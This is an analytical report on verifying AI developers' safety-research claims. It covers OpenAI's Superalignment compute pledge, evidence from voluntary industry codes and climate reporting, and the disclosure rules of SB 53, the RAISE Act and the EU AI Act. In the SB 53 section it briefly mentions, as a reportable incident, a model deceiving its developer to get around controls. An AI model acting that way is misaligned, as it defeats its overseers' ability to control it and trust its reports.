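Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues scored the safety policies that companies published for the 2023 Bletchley summit against the British government's recommendations. Wang and colleagues observe that this review and several similar assessments almost always find wide differences between companies, and that all of them are limited by how little outsiders can see. Because the Bletchley review assessed newly written documents, a good score showed only that a company had described or promised the right things. Checking whether the company did them requires another review a year or two later.

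The promise that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check. Each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai had signed but not published one.

Companies that did publish a policy have since changed it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company may have good reasons to revise its policy, but someone who reads only the current version can't tell which promises were weakened or dropped. Checking whether a company kept its promises therefore requires a dated copy of the original.

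### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The most specific promise any leading developer has made about safety research came from OpenAI in July 2023. The company announced a team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

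By May 2024 both had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 per cent. They said the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Quartz added in its summary of the story that the team's budget had never come close to the promised level, and that OpenAI hadn't immediately responded to a request for comment. OODA Loop carried a similar account from one team member, who may also have been one of Fortune's sources, so the reports rest on perhaps six people, all unnamed.

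One of Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI never made clear how it would count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. The difference is large because OpenAI's computing power was growing so fast. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023, then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, for a total of 1,500.

| Reading of the promise | Units for the research | Share of the four-year total |
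|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 300 | 20% |

Many people who saw the headline figure probably assumed the last reading. The words "to date" rule it out and fit the first reading best. The promise named a number, a purpose and a period, so it was more specific than almost anything in the Hiroshima filings, but its possible readings still differed by up to a factor of 15.

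OpenAI seems to have fallen short even on the easiest reading of its promise. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, on the website daily.dev, summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing power at 1–2 per cent. In the example above, an even pace would have required 5 units out of 100 in the first year. The comparison is rough, because the summary leaves out what the percentage is a share of. OpenAI might also have planned to catch up later, but it closed the team after ten months.

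OpenAI gave its main public answer in August 2024, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI had said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, which gives this reading some support. But "safety efforts" is a far wider category than controlling superhuman AI, and could include content filters, tests before a release and the part of ordinary training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. With a definition that broad, a company might reach 20 per cent without giving its researchers any more computing power. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure under either definition.

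### What departing staff have said

Leike wrote in a series of posts explaining his resignation that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point". He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quoted that remark again that August in a story naming eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so part of what the anonymous sources said also comes from a named source.

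Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended his criticism by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them and believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. Altman had a strong incentive to reject the criticism, so even this partial agreement has some value as evidence.

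David Robinson's departure in 2026 bears more directly on self-reports, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that Robinson had resigned and had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both statements can be true, since a company can delay a risky model and still have a culture that its own staff distrust. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's published reports with the evidence behind them. An example of a report that left out or softened a finding would be much more informative than a general verdict on the culture.

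Insiders know things that no scorecard can measure, such as who asked for chips, who refused and what reason they gave. But those who speak publicly are not a fair sample of the staff, and a run of angry resignations can come from a department where most people are satisfied. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it neglects their work, and the other 80 are satisfied. In one year, half of the 20 critics leave, along with 4 of the others. Critics would then make up 10 of the 14 people leaving, or 71 per cent, although they were only 20 per cent of the original team.

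Motives can also bias an account. Someone who has lost an internal argument may describe a reasonable decision as neglect, and almost every research team wants more computing power than it gets. Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, within weeks of leaving, which gave him some stake in OpenAI's reputation. But a researcher who cares about safety would naturally move to a company he thought took it more seriously.

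Other pressures keep people quiet. The Future of Life Institute's review of companies' records mentions disputes at OpenAI over contracts that barred former staff from criticising the company and put their shares in it at risk. Anthropic renounced such non-disparagement clauses in 2024. Meta obtained a ruling under which a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 fine each time she disparages the company. Whistleblower laws protect some reports of serious danger, but they may not cover a complaint that a research team got too few chips.

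Counting public critics is therefore a bad way to compare companies. The institute's reviewers disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no reported whistleblowers or cases of retaliation. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others thought the clean record worth noting.

Staff accounts are most persuasive when they describe a specific event and the company has the records to disprove them. The reports about the Superalignment team meet both conditions. OpenAI would know how many chips the team requested and received, and it could have answered its critics by publishing both numbers.

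## Voluntary reporting in other industries

American chemical companies adopted a joint safety code in 1989, and power companies began filing voluntary climate reports in the 1990s. The US government separately collected emissions data on companies in both industries. Researchers could therefore check whether companies that made promises or filed reports behaved better than those that didn't, a comparison nobody can yet make for AI safety research.

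### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Under Principle 7, which closely resembles Action 8 of the Hiroshima code, companies promise to carry out or support research into how their products, processes and waste affect people's health and the environment. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association set no pollution targets, and in the programme's first decade it expelled no members for failing to comply.

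King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) tested whether members of the programme reduced their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996. Around 130 of the companies belonged to the programme at the start and around 160 at the end. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with typical emissions for a plant of its size and line of business.

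The companies that joined were dirtier than those that stayed out, and they didn't catch up. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could have truthfully announced a large cut while falling behind its competitors.

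The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies changed status. Some of the data were also poor. King and Lenox estimated plants' size in earlier years from a figure for the change in output, and a later study found that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report that figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

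Members still benefited from the programme. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. A code can evidently protect an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner.

### Why joining is hard to separate from its effects

Companies that join a programme may already differ from those that don't, which researchers call the selection problem. Suppose that members' pollution falls by 30 per cent and other companies' by 10 per cent. If the members joined because they had already ordered new filters, their pollution would have fallen by 30 per cent anyway, and the programme caused none of the 20-point difference. Selection can also hide a real benefit if companies join because they are struggling and want help.

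Researchers have three main ways to deal with this. They can compare the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. It removes any lasting gap between the groups, such as older plants in one group, but not the effect of the filters already on order. They can also match each member with similar non-members, though only on things they can observe, such as size and profits. Or they can look for an "instrument", something that pushes a company to join but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution.

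Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* bases its instrumental variables on the way companies joined Responsible Care. A company signed up all its plants at once. If political pressure in New Jersey persuaded Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana became a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. This made it possible to compare such plants with similar ones outside the programme.

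Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others, which is more than a typical year's reduction. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), extended the sample to 3,278 plants. The method assumes that plants in the same company don't share cleaner technology. If Dow used a solution from a New Jersey plant in Louisiana, the comparison would be less reliable.

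### What outside certification changed

The trade association required independent certification from 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. An early analysis suggested that members' emissions then fell relative to those of non-members, although members still polluted more. Other researchers cited this analysis as evidence that outside checks work.

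The final version of that analysis did not support the claim. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Because certification became compulsory for all members at once, its effect is hard to separate in either study from anything else that affected members in particular around 2005.

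A likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors weren't checking pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explained in a 2013 draft that the certificate showed a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. It didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was in order.

Certification of management systems has had better results under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside audits. The same draft describes two studies as the most systematic on ISO 14001, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study found that certification indicated to outsiders that a company was working to improve its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions. The evidence is too mixed to dismiss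 such audits, but an AI company's certificate for "responsible AI management" would be weak evidence about its research.

These studies also do not establish whether outside assurance makes sustainability reports more accurate. A company's reports may be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it cuts its pollution. To test accuracy, researchers would have to compare audited and unaudited reports with independent measurements of the same activity.

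### Cheap and costly improvements in the Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins with a letter from its chief executive and then reports on its own progress every year. The UN doesn't verify the reports. In the early years, a company could go four years without filing a report before it lost its membership.

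Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, studied 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members of the UN Global Compact. They used analysts' ratings that record each company's "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Strengths include recycling programmes and written human rights policies, which are fairly cheap to introduce. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses in the supply chain, which cost much more to fix. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns tracked actual pollution but the environmental strengths didn't.

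Members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before they joined. After joining, they gained an average of about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to the trend among non-members. They improved on strengths, the cheap measures, but got worse on concerns, the costly ones. If Berliner and Prakash had combined strengths and concerns into a single score, joining would have looked beneficial.

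To check for selection, the study matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits. Both effects shrank by about a third but remained. The study also used as instruments the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined, at home and abroad, on the reasoning that companies copy their peers. This gave larger effects.

The study's main weakness is that it covers few members, most of them presumably large and well known. Joining a UN programme might also attract attention, so analysts might notice more abuses even if companies committed no more than before. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found no sign that members received extra scrutiny, but in that test the rise in concerns was only marginally significant. It is safer to conclude that membership failed to improve costly conduct than that it made companies worse.

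### Climate reports and measured emissions

The US Department of Energy used to run a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases. Power companies also had to give another federal agency detailed figures on the fuel they burned, which researchers could use to calculate their actual emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared those emissions with the registry reports. As a group, the companies in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas companies that stayed out reduced their emissions.

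An early version of the study covered 550 reports, and in 323 of them, or 59 per cent, the company's actual emissions had increased. Lyon said the problem was not that companies were lying, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007). The rules let them report on single projects instead of the whole company, and measure reductions against any of several years or even a hypothetical baseline. For example, a company whose emissions grew from 100 units to 110, but would have reached 115 without one efficiency project, could report a reduction of 5.

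The participants were mostly large companies facing growing demand for electricity, which could explain why their emissions rose. Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on carbon emissions per unit of output. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence that the reports were misleading than that the registry did harm. The department changed the rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures.

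CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that asks companies to disclose their emissions and climate plans to investors. *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013) examines how companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, responded between 2006 and 2008. Many answered the questionnaire without saying how much they emitted or how they had calculated it. The answers became more complete over the three years, but Stanny's results fit the theory that companies disclose as little as they can. OpenAI's answer to 6(c), which only referred readers to another question, was similarly minimal.

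CDP's record on emissions is better than the government registry's. In *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, Matisoff (2011) matched power plants whose owners took part in CDP with similar plants whose owners didn't. Participation was associated with lower carbon intensity (carbon emitted per unit of electricity) but not with lower total emissions. For example, a plant that raises its output from 1,000 to 1,100 megawatt-hours while still emitting 1,000 tonnes cuts its intensity by 9 per cent without reducing its emissions. Matisoff also found that compulsory reporting to state governments had no effect on either measure. The CDP comparison has a weakness, because managers who were already planning to improve efficiency may have been more willing to take part, and matching can't account for their plans.

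A more recent and less encouraging study, *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance* (2025), reports that voluntary disclosure often hid worsening performance in developed economies and wasn't linked to performance in developing ones. Companies' climate reporting has therefore been associated with better, worse and unchanged performance, depending on the programme and the measure.

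### Where members did behave better

The clearest success comes from Responsible Care itself, before outside certification. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied serious workplace accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Using instrumental variables to correct for selection into the programme, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

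The same programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. One plausible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing accidents. An explosion kills a company's own workers, stops production and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. By the same reasoning, voluntary AI programmes should work best for research on problems that hurt the developer, such as theft of its models, and worst for research on harms to outsiders.

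After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The evidence comes from a detailed case study that had no comparison group of non-members.

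Informed investors may also help. A study summarised by IESE Insight found that companies reduced their emissions after they started reporting to CDP, and that they were more likely to report if their major shareholders had signed up to use the data. The researchers concede that companies might have cut and disclosed their emissions to attract those investors, so disclosure may not have caused the cuts.

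Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* studies companies that were already publishing their emissions when a new rule made reporting mandatory. They had nothing new to reveal, but they cut their emissions afterwards. A change in a company's ranking against others predicted how much it cut. Comparison with competitors seems to have mattered more than disclosure alone, though the result may not apply to companies that reported only when required.

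King later reviewed this research in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and concluded that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial evaluation, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Successful programmes often use outside checkers too, but these are probably not enough by themselves, because Responsible Care added them without any measurable improvement.

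### How far the comparison holds for AI

Companies' carbon dioxide emissions can be compared in tonnes, but safety research has no equivalent unit. A count of eleven papers isn't a useful measure if ten are about copyright filters and one is about detecting deception. King and Lenox studied an unusually well-measured industry, and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

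The small number of AI companies is just as serious a problem. King and Lenox found a difference in companies' yearly improvement of about a ninth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary, and could detect it because they had nearly 9,000 observations. With one figure each for six members and six non-members, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, more than ten times as large, to pass the usual test of significance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison.

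Unlike filters on a chimney, research also spreads between companies. If a member publishes a better method for testing models and its competitors adopt it, the whole industry becomes safer, but the gap between members and non-members doesn't grow. Comparing the two groups could therefore miss the programme's main benefit.

Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but selection may work in the opposite direction in AI, where the companies that join voluntary schemes include those with the most safety research to show. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. A simple comparison of members and non-members would therefore probably make an AI programme look more effective than it is. The chemical industry's poor results also don't show that AI companies in the Hiroshima framework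 do less research than others.

The lessons about how to read a report carry over better because they don't depend on a common unit. The power companies' project reports show why someone reading about a new grant should ask what happened to the company's total support for outside research. A reader can also treat cheap and costly actions separately, as Berliner and Prakash did. Publishing a policy or joining a consortium is like starting a recycling programme, while giving safety teams scarce chips or delaying a product because of their findings is closer to cleaning up hazardous waste.

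Waiting for a definitive study isn't practical. The first strong evidence on Responsible Care came 11 years after the programme began, and the published assessment of certification came 14 years after the new rule. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. Researchers who want to evaluate the Hiroshima framework in the 2030s will need to know what each company was doing before it first filed, and what companies that never filed were doing at the time. Publication records will still exist, but staff numbers and computing budgets from 2024 will be much harder to recover unless someone collects them soon.

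## What the law requires and what regulators can check

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI company to report how much safety research it does. But several laws allow a regulator to punish a company for a false claim about its research and demand the records behind it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report its safety research? | Can a false claim bring a penalty? | Can the regulator demand records? |
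|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only how it manages catastrophic risk | Yes, if the claim is about catastrophic risk | Yes, by subpoena |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, by subpoena |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 for general-purpose models | No | Yes, if the company makes it to the regulator | Yes |
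| US consumer law | In force | No | Yes, if it could mislead consumers | Yes |
| US securities law | In force | Only if investors would need to know | Yes, if it misleads investors | Yes |

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

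When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish its risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) adds that the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

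None of these documents has to describe research. A company could comply fully by testing its models with methods others invented, without funding a study of its own.

The ban on false statements is more useful for testing research claims. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own framework. It also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and it isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. If a company wrote in its Hiroshima report that 40 researchers work on stopping its models from helping to make biological weapons, when the true number was eight, it would probably break the law. The same exaggeration about fairness research probably wouldn't, because unfair decisions are not a catastrophic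 risk under the law's definition.

The ban doesn't apply to statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a policy officer who relied on a slightly outdated list of projects. It might also protect one who never asked the research teams, although a court could decide that not asking was unreasonable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic spent that much on R&D about every 27 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on spending reported by R&D World. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost a large developer far more than the fine.

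A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception weakens this objection, and a large developer must still discuss the risks that its framework has to cover. But it doesn't have to mention research.

California can check more than it publishes. The attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years. Developers must also report serious incidents. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that its research had solved this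 kind of deception, a report of such an incident would be strong evidence against the claim.

### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of a federal override

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law, with additions on incidents, company ownership, penalties and oversight.

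Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer covered by New York's RAISE Act must publish about a new model. The list includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, but not research. New York also bans false or misleading statements. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

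The new office could matter more than the fines. Its rules on risk management might be able to include a request for how many safety researchers a company employs, although a company could argue in court that the legislature never authorised this.

The federal government could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order doesn't repeal any state law, because only Congress or a court can displace one.

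Members of Congress have drafted bills that would do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the same draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and would override state AI laws.

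Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applies. The House draft would suspend state laws, but it could still improve outside checks on research claims, because neither California nor New York requires regular audits. That would depend on whether the auditors had to look at research or only at tests of finished models.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers to obtain information. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

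Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. An inflated headcount in a reply to the Commission could therefore lead to a large fine, but the Act sets no fine for the same claim in a Hiroshima report.

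The companies must state in their technical documentation how much computing power they used to train a model, but not how much they used for safety research. The closest thing to a requirement on research effort is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the act. Under Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter, management must oversee how the company allocates resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources, which include staff, money, access to information and computing power, must be appropriate to the risks.

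These are the same inputs that outsiders have struggled to measure. But the code sets no minimum for any of them and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts. It also covers risk management as a whole, so a company could meet the measure with a large team of testers and hardly any researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the act and may have to explain its approach to the Commission in more detail.

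The Commission may request only the information it needs to assess whether a company complies with the AI Act. That would clearly include how much computing power a signatory allocates to its risk teams, but it might not include a grant to a university for theoretical work. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the answers. It could help readers by publishing the range of staff numbers that signatories report, without naming any company.

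### What regulators have punished so far

General laws against deception apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that matters to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors under similar principles.

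So far, regulators have mostly punished false claims about AI products. The companies below settled.

| Company and regulator | Claim | What the regulator alleged or found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, March 2024 | It used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments | It didn't have this ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
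| Pieces Technologies, Texas attorney general, September 2024 | Its hospital software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times | The figure was probably inaccurate | None |
| IntelliVision, FTC, December 2024 | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | It lacked the evidence to support this | None |
| Presto Automation, SEC, January 2025 | Its drive-through software removed the need for staff to take orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
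| Workado, FTC, April 2025 | Its software detected AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53 per cent | None |

The sums are small, partly because the companies were small. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can put the company under an order, and breaking the order is expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

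False claims about AI can also lead to criminal charges, including at small private companies. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were completing them by hand.

No regulator appears to have penalised an AI developer for exaggerating its safety research. The cases against IntelliVision and Pieces come closest, because both companies claimed to have measured a kind of harm. IntelliVision also said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people. A false statement about how many models a laboratory had tested for deception would be similar.

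An even closer case comes from finance, where Goldman Sachs Asset Management told clients that it researched companies' environmental and social records before choosing investments for certain funds. The SEC found that the firm's staff had completed many of the required questionnaires only after choosing the investments, and the firm paid $4 million in 2022. The SEC could prove this because the firm had a written procedure and dated records. An AI company that claims to complete certain safety studies before every release makes the same kind of promise.

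Claims about safety can cost a company much more. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The charges concerned what Boeing knew about a flaw in the aircraft, not how much it had spent studying flaws.

### Why vague answers are safer

American courts treat a company's very general praise of itself as "puffery", meaning statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A leading case is *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies for complying with the law and expected to keep allocating significant resources to compliance. Regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new customers. Its share price fell and investors sued. The appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case and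 called the statements "a textbook example of puffery".

OpenAI's statement that "we invest heavily" in alignment and safety research is very similar to Cigna's sentence about resources. A court would probably treat it the same way, whatever OpenAI spent.

Specific statements are riskier. In *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), the same court considered a prospectus in which a Chinese solar company described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. Investors alleged that its plant was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the lawsuit go ahead because the detailed description could reassure investors about a problem the company knew it had.

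A company is usually safest saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule just because a company left something out. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what the company left out. So a company that has cut its safety team by half can stay silent about it, but may face a lawsuit if it writes that the team "continues to grow".

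A cautious lawyer reviewing a report for publication has good reason to delete details. If a draft answer contains 20 details, such as partners' names, dates and sums, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Deleting the details removes that risk. Most small errors wouldn't lead to a penalty, because regulators and investors have to show that a false statement mattered, but the lawyer gets no credit for leaving the details in.

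The law on deception therefore makes specific claims more trustworthy but rarer. Readers can reasonably give more weight to a figure if the company could be sued over it. They can't conclude much from a missing figure, because a company with an excellent programme gets the same legal advice as one with a poor one.

If every large developer had to publish the share of its computing power that went to safety research, omitting the figure would be a violation, and inventing one would be a false statement of fact. Lawyers would then have a reason to make sure that someone had checked the records.

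The legislature would have to define the number carefully, because a company free to choose its own definition could count a whole stage of ordinary training as safety work and multiply its reported share several times over. A workable rule would define safety research, require the company to explain how it counted shared training runs, and protect companies from penalties for honest estimates. It could also accept a range, such as 2 to 4 per cent.

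In the United States, companies might challenge such a rule as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A state can more easily require companies to disclose plain facts about a product or service. A count of chip-hours seems factual, but a company could argue that classifying an experiment as "safety" is a matter of opinion.

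### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing is the best current example of a safety-focused company making written statements under strict liability. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, the company reported closing the sale of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

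Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The OECD has a similar disclaimer for Hiroshima reports, but buyers of shares have a remedy that readers of those reports don't. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed the registration statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

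The damages depend on how far the share price falls. Suppose the price drops from $83 to $63 after a false claim comes to light, but Anthropic can show that $15 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares. Investors could recover the other $5 a share. If every share in the offering qualified, the total would be about $5.6 billion, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

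This remedy protects investors' money. If Anthropic exaggerated its safety research and its share price didn't move when the truth came out, investors would have no losses to recover, even if the public had been badly misled. A false claim about revenue would be much riskier for the company.

Risk warnings make up about 30 per cent of Anthropic's prospectus (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). One concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company has a strong legal reason to write such warnings, because investors can't easily complain later about a danger it told them about. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

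It is much less specific about what it does to reduce those risks. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. By his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development of advanced models only if the whole industry does the same. Outsiders can test the first claim, since the evaluators will know what access they have.

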